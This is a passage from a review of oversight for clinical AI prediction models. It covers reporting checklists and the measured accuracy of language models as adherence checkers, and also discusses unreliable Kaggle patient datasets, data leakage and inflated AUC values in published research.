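| Before clearance | Validation on existing records from diverse patients, with their demographics reported |
| Around clearance | A prospective study of at least 500 patients in normal clinical work, to test safety and usability |
| After clearance | A trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients, measuring patient outcomes and comparing subgroups |

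After that, hospitals and regulators would track versions, monitor for bias and declining performance, and retest the model when certain triggers occur. Abulibdeh and colleagues also want insurers to pay for demonstrated benefit instead of regulatory status.

They defend the 500-patient minimum on the grounds that most existing trials fall short of it, but that does not show that 500 is enough. If the outcome affects 2% of patients, a 500-patient study will include about ten cases, too few to learn much about subgroups. But a larger minimum would make trials more expensive, and they already identify cost as an obstacle. Companies gain little from expensive trials while clearance alone brings in revenue, and a developer may have replaced the software by the time a trial ends. A reporting check avoids this last problem because anyone can repeat it for each new version at almost no cost, although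 the new documents may reveal little about how that version performs.

This position also depends on disclosure more than its slogans suggest. Abulibdeh and colleagues make transparency their first step. They want journals and funders to enforce CONSORT-AI and its companion for trial protocols, SPIRIT-AI, because they argue that negative results will otherwise stay hidden. Their team and Lee's both used public records to establish which devices had evidence behind them, so neither could count tests that a manufacturer kept to itself. Hospitals could not use the results of clinical tests that were inadequately reported.

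### What meaningful oversight requires

Oversight of a clinical model is meaningful if it detects a problem with the model, is right about the problem, and changes how people build or use the model. If any of these steps fails, the oversight does not help patients.

Suppose the first draft of the paper in the earlier example does not mention that the developers dropped the 400 patients without a blood test. A checker flags the item on missing data, an editor confirms the omission, and the authors add a sentence about the 400 patients. The paper now satisfies the item, but the model has not changed. Patients benefit only if someone acts on the new sentence, for instance if a reviewer demands a new analysis or a hospital decides not to buy the model.

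Losses at each step add up quickly. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 papers have a serious hidden flaw. A checker flags 60 of those and wrongly flags 90 others, so only 40% of its flags are right. If editors have time to pursue half the flags, they will query about 30 of the flawed papers. If a third of those queries lead someone to correct the model or stop using it, the process has dealt with 10 of the 100 flaws. The checker's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how much oversight it provides.

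The consequence depends on who receives the result. Collins and colleagues list actions for many groups, four of which bear directly on this:

| Who acts | Action proposed by Collins and colleagues | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Journal editors | Require authors to follow TRIPOD+AI and submit a completed checklist | The paper |
| Funders | Recommend or require TRIPOD+AI for the research they pay for | Papers from funded projects |
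| Regulators | Use TRIPOD+AI to assess how completely manufacturers report clinical investigations | The evidence behind a clearance decision |
| Healthcare professionals | Verify that enough details are available before buying or using a model | Whether patients encounter the model |

Editors and funders have the most obvious use for automated checks, but their decisions mainly affect papers. A hospital can keep a badly documented model away from its patients, and a regulator might keep it away from patients across a whole country. The benefits Collins and colleagues list for regulators are closer agreement between a model's reported and approved uses, better alignment with good practice, and more published reports. They do not propose that regulators refuse clearance over poor reporting.

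Dai's proposal has a much stronger consequence, because a company whose clearance lapses can no longer sell the device. Its weakness is that a harmful model could stay in use for five years before the deadline, unless monitoring caught the problem earlier. The proposal would also not cover models that do not need clearance. Triage falls between the two, since expert verification makes a finding more likely to be right but means fewer papers can be checked.

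### The disputed facts

The positions rest partly on values, such as how much evidence a hospital should demand before using a new tool. But they also depend on questions that researchers can investigate:

1. **How accurately do language models judge adherence?** The case for checks as a layer of oversight requires them to notice omissions about as reliably as experts do. Otherwise someone has to verify their work, as the supporters of triage maintain.

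2. **Do papers describe what researchers did?** A false statement can satisfy a checklist item as easily as a true one. Expert verification offers little protection if the expert reads only the same paper.

3. **Do better studies produce models that perform better in new patients?** If they do, flaws visible in a paper could serve as an early warning. If not, hospitals will have to rely on testing.

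4. **Does missing evidence predict device recalls?** *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 cohort study, links missing information on clinical performance to a higher risk of recall. Supporters of reporting checks could take this as a sign that gaps in documents matter, while Dai and colleagues would put it down to a lack of testing.

5. **Do checks reach the models that hospitals use, and do the better-documented ones perform better?** Checking every journal article will not help patients much if hospitals mostly run products that no article describes.

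6. **Does checking change what authors do?** De Kanter and colleagues expect scores to encourage compliance. But *Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors*, a 2026 study of observational research in rheumatology, cites earlier work in which many authors regarded the checklist as a time-consuming administrative requirement. Authors who see it that way may add the missing sentences without changing how they build or test their models.

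## How accurately language models judge adherence

The better language models agree with human assessors on about 80% to 93% of checklist items. But authors report most of the items in a typical trial paper, so a checker can miss half of the omissions and still judge most items correctly. Accuracy also varies with the model, the prompt and the human ratings that researchers take as correct.

Zeng and colleagues, who are preparing a systematic review of these tools, report that nobody has yet synthesised the evidence, so this section relies on individual tests. Almost all the tests compare a language model's verdicts with human verdicts on the same papers, and only a handful used papers on clinical AI. The tests can show whether a checker finds gaps in a paper, but none of the researchers examined how the clinical models in those papers performed.

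### Tests on clinical AI papers

Luo and colleagues ran the most direct test, in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*. They gave six language models 41 reports of trials of AI interventions and asked whether each report covered each of 11 CONSORT-AI items. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 from early 2024. The team took the correct answers from a published systematic review in which researchers had already scored the trials by hand. The best model, a version of GPT-4, matched the review on 86.5% of items, so it got about one and a half items wrong per trial. The worst, a version of GPT-3.5, matched it on 61.9%.

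Some items were much harder than others. Averaged over the six models, agreement was above 80% for four items, including the intended use of the AI and its output. It was 48.8%, about the same as a coin toss, for the item on inclusion and exclusion criteria for input data. This item asks for the rules that decide which data the software accepts, such as a minimum image resolution. Trial reports also state which patients can take part, and for one trial GPT-4 extracted the patient age range instead of the image resolution limit. Luo and colleagues advise against using language models for this item.

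The models also did badly on the item about the algorithm's version, but their judgments may have been better than the human raters'. Many reports gave the date when developers built the algorithm but no version number. The human raters seem to have accepted the date as enough, while the models did not. A date does not identify the version, so an editor might well prefer the stricter reading.

Luo and colleagues also give a figure for each item that they call recall, but they define it as true positives divided by the sum of true and false positives. That is the usual definition of precision, the share of "reported" verdicts that are right. Recall normally means the share of reported items that a checker finds. A checker that finds only one of ten reported items, with no false positives, has 100% precision but 10% recall. Neither measure gives the share of omissions that the checker catches,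 which is what an editor most needs to know.

*RAPID* tested one program on two checklists. The program was right on 92% of the general CONSORT items in 50 ordinary trials and on 84% of the AI items in 41 trials of AI tools. The passages it extracted also matched the human annotations less often for the AI items (73% against 81%). AI items may be harder to judge, but the gap could also come from differences between the two sets of trials. Luo and colleagues also used 41 AI trials in their test, so the two tests may share papers and their similar results may not be independent.

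Tripathi and colleagues tested their program on 2025 papers about AI in radiology. The program used Llama 3.1, an open model that can run on an ordinary computer, and was right on 88% of items. Accuracy was 93.3% for papers that applied an existing language model with little customization and 80% for papers that described new model designs, advanced techniques or fine-tuning. Clinical prediction model papers are probably closer to the second group, because they also have to explain how the researchers built a model. Most errors involved details that authors had implied or spread over several sections. The program processed each paper in blocks of 5,000 characters and sometimes missed details outside the current block.

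The 88% may slightly understate the program's accuracy. When a paper lacked the required information, the program sometimes correctly gave no answer, and the strict scoring rule counted this as an error. But the program must first choose the right checklist, and it chose one for a fifth of the papers to which no checklist applied.

*Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the only test of a language model's judgments on TRIPOD+AI items. A system of AI agents planned three studies, trained the prediction models and wrote the papers. The studies covered readmission to intensive care, kidney injury after surgery, and progression from prediabetes to diabetes. The language model Claude Sonnet and a human evaluator then checked each paper against 28 items derived from TRIPOD+AI. The language model's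 scores averaged 96%, and the human's averaged 82%.

The language model was too lenient in three places:

- **Novelty.** It often accepted a well-structured method as an original contribution, while the human wanted clearer evidence of originality.
- **Code.** It accepted "available upon request", while the human required a public repository.
- **Figures.** It often failed to notice that the text did not refer to a figure or described it inaccurately.

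The language model's judgment about code was easier to defend than its errors with figures, because TRIPOD+AI allows restricted access if the paper discloses the restriction.

Claude Sonnet had also written the papers it graded, using a prompt based on the same guideline. Even so, both evaluators found gaps in the reporting of calibration, subgroup results and external validation. Kim and colleagues call the agreement substantial, with a kappa of 0.70, but this is hard to reconcile with their percentages. If all items count equally, two raters who pass 96% and 82% of them cannot reach a kappa much above 0.35. The percentages may be averages over the checklist's nine sections, which would give extra weight to sections with few items.

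### Tests on other medical papers

*AutoReporter* describes the broadest test. It compared several language models and eight combinations of prompting and retrieval methods, and chose the reasoning model o3-mini with a plain prompt, no worked examples and no retrieval. This setup was right on about 90% of items in trial reports and 92% in trial protocols. *AutoReporter* then tested it on 506 studies from ten systematic reviews, each of which had used a different guideline. Average accuracy was 91.8%, and agreement with the human ratings was substantial in nine of the ten reviews.

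High figures like these are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang, Ying and colleagues provide one in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Assessing the Adherence of Randomized Controlled Trial Publications*. They asked GPT-4o 119 narrow questions about trial protocols and results, and compared its answers with those of a rule that always gave the most common answer to each question. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.856. The rule, which ignored the paper being assessed, scored 0.764.

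Overall accuracy also did not show the models' weakness with omissions, which was the reason He and colleagues recommended triage. Pairs of trained assessors judged 150 trial reports on 37 CONSORT items. Of the 5,550 verdicts, about 70% were adequately reported, 15% inadequately reported or missing, and 15% not applicable. A model that called every item adequate would therefore be right about 70% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two best of the 16 language models, was right 80.6% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.28.

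GPT-5 mini had the best F1 for inadequate or missing items, at 0.385, and GPT-4o scored 0.166. A checker with an F1 of 0.385 might find 38.5% of these items and be right in 38.5% of its flags. The prompt probably lowered the scores. The models had to list only the items that were missing or not applicable, so any item a model overlooked counted as adequately reported. A prompt that required a verdict and a quotation for every item would not treat overlooked items as adequate by default.

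In *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, Kataoka and colleagues tested ten language models on systematic reviews and later added two more. The models averaged 45% accuracy when given only the review and about 79% when also given the checklist, regardless of the checklist's file format. The team then ran Qwen3-Max on 120 reviews and found a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 49.3%.

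Kataoka and colleagues define a positive as an item that the human assessors marked "Yes", meaning reported. Sensitivity is therefore the share of reported items that a model identifies, and specificity is the share of missing items that it identifies. Readers who think of a checker as a detector of omissions could easily reverse the two. Qwen3-Max confirmed 95.1% of the reported items and caught 49.3% of the missing ones.

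The definition also undermines one of their recommendations. They suggest high-sensitivity models, such as GPT-4o and the Qwen3 models, for initial screening to minimize missed items. Under their definition, these models rarely flag items that a paper reports, but they also miss many that it omits. In one comparison, GPT-4o caught only 33.9% of omissions, while GPT-5 caught 85.7%. Of the models compared, GPT-5 is the best choice for an editor looking for omissions.

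Qwen3-Max's errors were concentrated in certain items. For 14 items, it missed every omission. For example, it passed all 92 reviews that did not adequately report their methods for tabulating or displaying results. It did far better on funding statements in abstracts, where it wrongly passed only one of 113. A funding statement is easy to recognise, but a model can mistake almost any table for a description of the methods used to display results.

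The most encouraging results on omissions come from Di Girolamo, Meursinge Reynders and Di Girolamo, in *Pragmatic Assessment of Different AI Large Language Models for Extraction of CONSORT Items*. In February 2025 they gave three chatbots 50 trial manuscripts as first submitted to The BMJ, before peer review, which is when a journal would use a checker. The abstract gives sensitivity and specificity without specifying whether a positive is a reported item or a missing one. But overall accuracy is an average of the two, weighted by the shares of positives and negatives, so the figures imply that positives made up 13% to 16% of the items. Since The BMJ went on to publish all 50 trials, this minority is almost certainly the missing items.

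On that reading, Gemini 2.0 Flash caught nearly all the omissions and wrongly flagged few reported items:

| Test | Language model | Reported items confirmed | Missing items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kataoka and colleagues, 10 reviews | GPT-4o | 97.3% | 33.9% |
| Kataoka and colleagues, 10 reviews | GPT-5 | 77.2% | 85.7% |
| Kataoka and colleagues, 120 reviews | Qwen3-Max | 95.1% | 49.3% |
| Di Girolamo and colleagues, 50 trials | GPT-4o | 65.9% | 61.3% |
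| Di Girolamo and colleagues, 50 trials | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.4% | 56.1% |
| Di Girolamo and colleagues, 50 trials | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 97.6% |

The Gemini result calls for caution because only one person produced the reference ratings and the percentages leave out items for which the chatbot gave no verdict. Gemini skipped 12% of items, Claude 20% and ChatGPT 4%. If skipped items count as errors, Gemini's accuracy falls from 93% to 82% and Claude's from 93% to 74%.

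### What the errors do to an adherence score

Suppose a paper on a prediction model reports 40 of 100 applicable items, which is close to the average that human assessors found in the machine learning papers from 2018 and 2019. A checker with the error rates of Qwen3-Max would pass 38 of the 40 reported items and about 30 of the 60 missing ones, so it would put adherence at about 68% instead of 40%.

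An editor who verified only the flags would have trouble noticing, because 30 of the 32 would be right.

GPT-5's error rates produce a different problem:

| Error rates from | Reported items passed (of 40) | Missing items passed (of 60) | Adherence score | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 38 | 30 | 68% | 32 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 9 | about 40% | 18 |

With GPT-5's rates, 18 of the 100 verdicts are wrong, but the score is almost exactly right because the checker wrongly flags nine reported items and wrongly passes nine missing ones. Comparing only average scores would make this checker look nearly perfect, even though nine of the 60 flags an author received would be mistaken.

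When a positive is a reported item, the general formula is:

adherence score = (true adherence × sensitivity) + (1 − true adherence) × (1 − specificity)

With the Qwen3-Max rates, a paper that reported nothing would score 51% and a paper that reported everything would score 95%. Because the full range of reporting quality spans only 44 percentage points, a real improvement of ten points would appear as an improvement of about four. The planned monitoring of reporting over time could therefore fail to distinguish modest progress from noise.

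If the error rates are known, a researcher can invert the formula to estimate the true average for a large group of papers. A score of 68% would become 40% again. But the rates have to come from the same kind of paper and the same checklist, and those in the example come from systematic reviews. No one seems to have published rates for TRIPOD+AI. The correction also does not show which items an individual paper omits, so it does not help an author or a reviewer.

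### Why omissions are harder to judge than statements

A checker needs only one suitable sentence to confirm that a paper justifies its sample size, but it has to search the whole text, including supplements and figures, to establish that the paper gives no justification. It also has to reject every related passage that doesn't answer the item.

He and colleagues found that language models often confused two parts of randomisation. One CONSORT item covers how the researchers generated the random sequence of treatments, such as by computer. Another covers how they hid the next treatment from the staff enrolling patients, because staff who know it may hold back a particular patient. The models cited text about generating the sequence as evidence that the researchers had hidden it. The models tested by Luo and colleagues made the same kind of mistake when they took criteria for patients as criteria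 for data. In a prediction model paper, a sentence about validation on held-back records could mislead a checker looking for external validation.

Invented evidence seems to be a much smaller problem than misjudged evidence. Luo and colleagues found no fabricated quotations, and Tripathi and colleagues observed no unsupported content. Most of the language models' errors came from misjudging passages that really were in the paper, and an editor can catch these errors by reading the quoted passage.

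A stricter prompt can reduce false passes, but it may produce more false flags. Bilgin and colleagues found signs of this in *Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors*, which tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on STROBE, the reporting guideline for observational studies. Their prompt told the models not to infer missing details. On the item that asks how researchers dealt with patients who dropped out of follow-up, Gemini and the senior human reviewer agreed less often than chance would predict. Bilgin and colleagues suggest that an experienced reviewer can often work out the answer from a table or flowchart, while the models needed it stated in the text. They cannot tell who was right, because a reviewer who infers an answer may be crediting a paper with something it did not report.

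How strict the prompt should be depends on who uses the result. A checker for authors can be strict, because an author can dismiss a false flag in seconds by pointing to the right paragraph. Someone scoring thousands of papers automatically has no author to consult, and both false flags and missed omissions go into the results.

### How much scores vary between and within language models

The choice of language model can change a paper's score considerably. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) compared three models on the same 20 immunology trials, using the same prompt. The average score was 80.8% with ChatGPT-4o, 64.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. At a pass mark of 90%, five trials would have passed with ChatGPT and none with either of the other models.

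The models also disagreed about individual items, with kappa between pairs of models ranging from 0.31 to 0.49. They agreed almost completely on whether a paper gave its background and objectives, and disagreed most about whether it explained why the trial ended and whether it described how similar the treatments looked in a blinded trial. Tsybulnik and colleagues think the models may differ in how strictly they treat partial reporting. The study's scoring rule may also have contributed, because it gave zero points for items that did not apply. A model that correctly marked the item on similarity as not applicable to an unblinded trial would therefore lower that trial's score.

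Without human ratings of these trials, the results cannot show which model was most accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest of the three, is also the model Kim and colleagues used throughout their experiments, where it gave its own papers 96%. The papers, checklists and scoring rules were all different, so a model that is strict in one setting may not be strict in another.

Repeated runs of the same model agree much better. Bilgin and colleagues ran ChatGPT-5.2 three times on nine papers and found almost perfect agreement between runs. Luo and colleagues repeated their queries for ten trials, with the models set to minimize randomness, and got the same answers. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on newer models in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*. They asked seven models to extract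 measurements and experimental conditions from 18 laboratory papers, five times each. The models were right in all five runs for 76% of the details, wrong in all five for 4%, and right in only some runs for 19%.

Romanov and colleagues recommend running the model at least five times and taking the majority answer. This removes random errors but leaves systematic ones, such as a misunderstanding of what an item requires. Using several different models can help with those, because items on which they disagree are good candidates for human review. Tsybulnik and colleagues found that the average rating of their three models was considerably more reliable than that of any single model. However, neither method will reveal a misunderstanding that all the models share.

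### Disagreement between human assessors

Every accuracy figure in these tests assumes that the human verdicts are right. Luo and colleagues re-scored the 41 AI trials, and their verdicts agreed with those of the systematic review with a kappa of 0.65. The best model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 81.6% when the same answers were scored against the new ratings. They also concluded that the review had judged some items incorrectly, so some of the models' correct answers had been marked wrong.

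Human assessors struggle with much the same items as language models. Tsybulnik and colleagues cite a study in which two trained reviewers agreed completely on explicit matters such as inclusion criteria, but reached a kappa of only 0.53 on whether researchers had concealed the sequence of treatments. In the rheumatology test, Bilgin and colleagues declined to calculate accuracy because, they argued, reporting has no absolute ground truth. They compared the language models with five human reviewers and with checklists the papers' authors had completed. Overall agreement was 85%, which also reflects disagreements among the humans. On whether papers described their sensitivity analyses, the language models agreed more with the senior reviewer than with the authors, while junior reviewers tended to side with the authors.

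Their sample was probably easier to assess than most. They screened 189 papers but could use only the 17 with a complete, accessible checklist. Authors who publish a checklist may also report more clearly.

Humans can agree much better when the questions are narrow. Jiang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.94 between their annotators after breaking the guidelines into questions with fixed answers, such as whether a manuscript mentions the dose, frequency or duration of a drug treatment. These are easier to answer than whether the intervention was described in sufficient detail. Two experts rated only 25 of the 100 trials, but the difference from 0.65 is large enough to suggest that much of the disagreement elsewhere comes from the wording of the items.

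The TRIPOD+AI scoring tool by de Kanter and colleagues already divides that guideline in a similar way, into 136 elements. The most useful next experiment for clinical prediction models would be to test language models on those elements, with at least two human assessors per paper. This would show whether a checker disagrees with the assessors more than they disagree with each other. If two experts agree on 85% of the elements and the checker agrees with each of them on 85%, the checker is about as reliable as a third expert.

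### Results for newer models

Most of these results come from language models released in 2024 and 2025, so current checkers may make fewer errors. In the tests by Kataoka and colleagues, GPT-5 caught far more omissions than GPT-4o, but it also wrongly flagged more reported items as missing. Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, both added late to the study, scored 81.3% and 80.2%, while Grok-4 Fast, an older and much cheaper model, scored 83.0%. That comparison used only ten reviews, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Inconsistent human ratings may also keep the scores of good models close together.

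Romanov and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in this literature, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 extracted 95.7% of the details correctly with a prompt written by an expert. Models can improve quickly between versions. For example, DeepSeek V4 scored 17.6 percentage points higher than DeepSeek V3.2. The models found nearly all the numerical values, but matched a value to the right biological preparation in only 81% of cases. When almost all the models disagreed with the human reference data, the data were sometimes wrong, and the researchers corrected several errors as a result.

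That experiment tested the extraction of facts, which is easier than deciding that a fact is missing. In the same study, language models applied published guidelines to papers from an unrelated field, and their results closely matched those of human judges. The team still recommends that researchers settle disputed cases. No published test seems to cover the models released since then, which may well be better at finding omissions.

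A journal can test how well a particular model finds omissions without waiting for a new study. If two people score 20 papers on 50 items, and the papers omit 60% of the items on average, the journal has 600 known omissions on which to test any model and prompt. It can repeat the test in an afternoon whenever the software changes.

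## When a paper misstates or omits what was done

Even a checker that never misread a paper could only establish what the authors wrote. Authors can describe patients who never existed, call a test set independent when it isn't, or report the best of fifty models as if it were the only one. They can also do careful work and leave it out of the paper.

### Two datasets of unknown origin

The best-documented case comes from Kaggle, a Google-owned website where people upload datasets and compete to build models from them. Alexander Gibson, a PhD student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia, was looking for data there and found two popular tables of patient records, on stroke and diabetes, with no account of where they came from. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) assesses both tables on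 nine TRIPOD+AI items about data provenance, the record of who collected a dataset, from whom, where, when and how. Both tables scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026). The team then found 125 peer-reviewed studies that had built clinical prediction models from one or the other.

The data also looked odd. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that the datasets contained thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values. Real patient records usually have gaps, because staff don't measure everything in everyone. Neither sign is conclusive, because some real patients will look identical in a table with about ten columns of rounded values, and an uploader may have deleted the incomplete rows. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026) quotes a Nature report that the oddities led the team to suspect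 fabrication, but the published paper concludes only that nobody can verify the data's authenticity. That alone makes the data unsuitable, because nobody can tell which patients the predictions apply to without knowing who the original patients were.

Gibson and colleagues found evidence, apparently from statements in the papers themselves, that three of the models were in clinical use. Retraction Watch describes one article that said a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that claimed its model had diagnosed a stroke, and a third whose authors said they were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic. These authors were unreliable about their data and may have been unreliable about clinical use too. None of the published accounts identifies a patient harmed by one of these models.

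There is firmer evidence that the models spread in other ways. A medical device patent registered to two Californian universities cites one of the models, and 86 review articles cite the studies. Adrian Barnett, a statistician who supervises Gibson, told Retraction Watch that there is "a kind of laundering effect", since few readers of a review go back to the original data. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that developers built 11 more models into computer or phone tools, and that two stroke risk calculators were still online. Most of the papers encouraged such use; 67% of those on stroke and 80% of those on diabetes made practical recommendations.

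### How journals, authors and Kaggle responded

Journals had retracted seven of the 125 articles (about 6%) by July 10, 2026, according to QUT, up from three in May. Elsevier and MDPI, which together had published 20 of the articles, told Retraction Watch in May that they were investigating or would do so.

Some authors defended the data by pointing to its popularity. When Gibson and Barnett raised concerns about one paper on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, its corresponding author cited 25 other articles that had used the same dataset. Scientific Reports retracted the paper in April because its authors could not say where the data came from. In early July, another stroke preprint's authors defended their use of the stroke table by calling it "widely adopted". Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) points out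 that they cited its use in more than 100 articles, a figure they took from the research warning against it.

Kaggle said it relies on users to describe what they upload and that synthetic data are "entirely legitimate" on the site. It said such datasets are meant for benchmarking and development, not as primary evidence for medical decisions. This is a reasonable position for a website where students practise, but it leaves journals to notice when a practice dataset appears in a clinical paper, and they mostly failed to do so.

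Kaggle did remove a third dataset, of photographs that supposedly showed stroke patients with drooping faces. It included pictures of Sylvester Stallone as Rambo and of people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial droop. Barnett had earlier told Kaggle that the collection was scientific nonsense, but the company acted only after a Canadian dental journal complained that some of the photographs infringed its copyright. The stroke table was still online in late July.

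### What a provenance check would catch

A check for missing provenance would have flagged every paper that gave no source for its data. An editor could then have asked the authors where the records came from before anyone cited the papers or built tools from them, and many authors would have had no answer. Scientific Reports asked only after publication, and retracted papers when the authors could not answer. Most of the papers also lacked an ethics statement, an omission that software can easily detect.

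Other authors did name a source, but not the same one. Two papers referred to clinics in Bangladesh. Others attributed the data to clinical volunteers, to "prestigious healthcare organizations" including the World Health Organization, or to electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. Barnett thinks most of these authors were lying. Some may have copied the attribution from an earlier paper. Either way, a checker reading one paper at a time would find a stated source and could mark the item as reported.

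*Benchmarking Ensemble Machine Learning Algorithms for the Early Prediction of Stroke* (2026), a preprint that used the Kaggle stroke table, illustrates how complete such a paper can look. It states that it follows TRIPOD, and it includes much of what a checker would search for:

| Subject | What the preprint states |
|---|---|
| Source of data | A retrospective multi-center cohort of 5,110 patients, from a McKinsey repository of health records |
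| Missing data | Body mass index was missing for 3.8% of patients and replaced with the median |
| Performance | AUC of 0.842, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.86 |
| Calibration | A calibration plot and a summary score |
| Data availability | A link to the Kaggle page |

A strict checker would still flag the lack of collection dates and hospital names. A very attentive reader would also find contradictions. The preprint says that it included adults with complete data for the main predictors, but one of its work-type categories is "Children", and missing body mass index values were filled in. A checker that takes the items one by one does not need to compare these statements. The preprint's conclusion supports deploying the model for stroke screening in primary care.

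In *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!*, the pseudonymous blogger Smut Clyde (2026) describes a paper on diabetic eye disease by Alkharashi and colleagues that gives three incompatible accounts of its data. The paper cites a Zenodo deposit that contains no data, a Kaggle competition whose images were never public, and a set of 100 photographs that does not match the paper's description. Software that compared all of a paper's statements about its data could catch this kind of inconsistency, but would miss a false account repeated consistently.

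Honest reporting doesn't make doubtful data suitable for clinical use either. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* states plainly that its authors could not confirm whether their 1,000 records came from real patients, and it treats the records as a benchmark for comparing methods. A checker should give the authors credit for disclosing this, even though it is a reason for a hospital not to use the model.

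### Checking the data as well as the paper

The simplest addition would be to have the software open the link to the data. It can confirm that a deposit contains data, count duplicates and missing values, and compare the number of records with the number in the paper. In the Kaggle case, this would have taken minutes and worked whatever source the authors named.

Tracing copies of a dataset takes more effort, but it can expose errors that can't be seen in a single copy. Since 2023, more than a dozen papers have reported models that predict blood type from fingerprints. According to Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026), researchers in Australia found that the Kaggle collections used in these papers all appear to come from one set of prints, which has no blood type information. If so, someone added the blood type labels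 later, with no known basis, and the models learned from them. An author who accurately reported using one of these collections could still be wrong about what it contains.

Copied datasets also make validation unreliable. *Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset* (2026), an entry on the Mendeley Data repository, is described much like the Kaggle stroke table and lists the same kinds of variables. Comparing the records would show whether it is a copy. If it is, a researcher who trained a model on the Kaggle version and tested it on the Mendeley version could report an external validation in good faith, even though the patients were the same.

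An easier check would compare papers with each other. A program could record the dataset link and stated source in every paper it reads, and flag any link that different authors attribute to different sources. This would have exposed the conflicting attributions to Bangladesh and McKinsey without anyone opening the data.

All of these checks have limits. Someone who simulates patients carefully can include realistic gaps and avoid duplicates. Outsiders usually can't open hospital records, so a journal would have to ask for other proof, such as an ethics approval or a contact at the hospital. The checks could also penalise openness, because a team that shares its data can fail tests that can't be run on private data.

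No one yet knows how common bad datasets are. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, about 30.5% of the 213 studies used data from Kaggle, and another 7.5% named no dataset. The Kaggle figure shows how heavily some fields rely on the site, but not how much of the data is unsound. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out.

### Data leakage

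Data leakage can also make a model look better than it is, even when the patients are real. It occurs when information the model should not have, often from the test set, gets into its training. The test then partly measures what the model has memorised.

One common error comes from how researchers handle rare outcomes. The Kaggle stroke table has 249 records with a stroke and 4,861 without. A model trained on such data may do well overall by predicting almost no strokes, so researchers often add copies of the stroke records, or synthetic records that blend similar patients. Balancing this table with copies would require each stroke record to appear about 20 times. If the researchers then set aside a random fifth of the enlarged table for testing, nearly every stroke record in the test set would also have copies in the training data. They should split the table first and add copies only to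 the training part.

*Predicting stroke occurrence* (2025), a personal project page, identifies more than nine published papers that made this mistake with an open stroke dataset. The models in the project performed worse when the steps were done in the right order. Duplicates in the original data can cause the same problem, even if the researchers split the table correctly.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, collected cases of this kind in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, published in 2023. They found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. The errors included overlap between training and test data, and predictors that reveal the outcome, such as a patient's use of blood pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that used machine learning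 to predict civil wars. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression.

The effect of leakage varies in size. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues measured it in 2024 with models that predict personal characteristics from brain scans. Performance rose sharply when they chose the predictors using the whole dataset, or let the same person appear in both the training and test data. Several other forms of leakage made little difference, and the effects were generally worse in small datasets. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* cites an audit of medical papers in which leakage raised the AUC by up to 0.05, which was enough to rank a worse model above a better one.

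A reader can sometimes detect leakage from the text. For example, a checker could look for a statement that the authors balanced the data before splitting it, although this would be a judgment about risk of bias, not about reporting. If the paper says only that the test set was independent, someone has to examine the code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a form on which authors would explain why their study has no leakage, but acknowledged that nobody could verify the answers without the code and data.

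### AUC values just above round numbers

Researchers can also inflate a model's reported performance by trying many analyses and reporting the best. Textbooks and papers often call an AUC above 0.7 acceptable, above 0.8 excellent and above 0.9 outstanding. These cut-offs have no scientific basis, but they give authors a target.

White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, looked for signs that researchers were aiming for threshold AUC values. They searched over 19 million PubMed abstracts with a program that extracted 306,888 AUC values. When they checked 108 abstracts with AUC values by hand, the program had identified 98% of them correctly. If nobody were aiming for a threshold, the values should form a smooth curve, so they counted the values in bands of 0.01 and compared the counts with such a curve. They found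 clear excesses just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and shortfalls just below, amounting to thousands of unexpected results. Rounding to one decimal place does not explain the pattern, because they excluded values such as "0.8".

Journals might produce a similar pattern by rejecting models that fall just short of a threshold. White and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for PLOS ONE, which does not select papers for novelty or impact, and found a similar pattern. That makes rejection by journals a less likely explanation, though authors may still choose not to submit their weaker models. Whichever explanation is right, published AUCs as a group are probably too high. White and colleagues think this partly explains why published models perform worse when other researchers test them.

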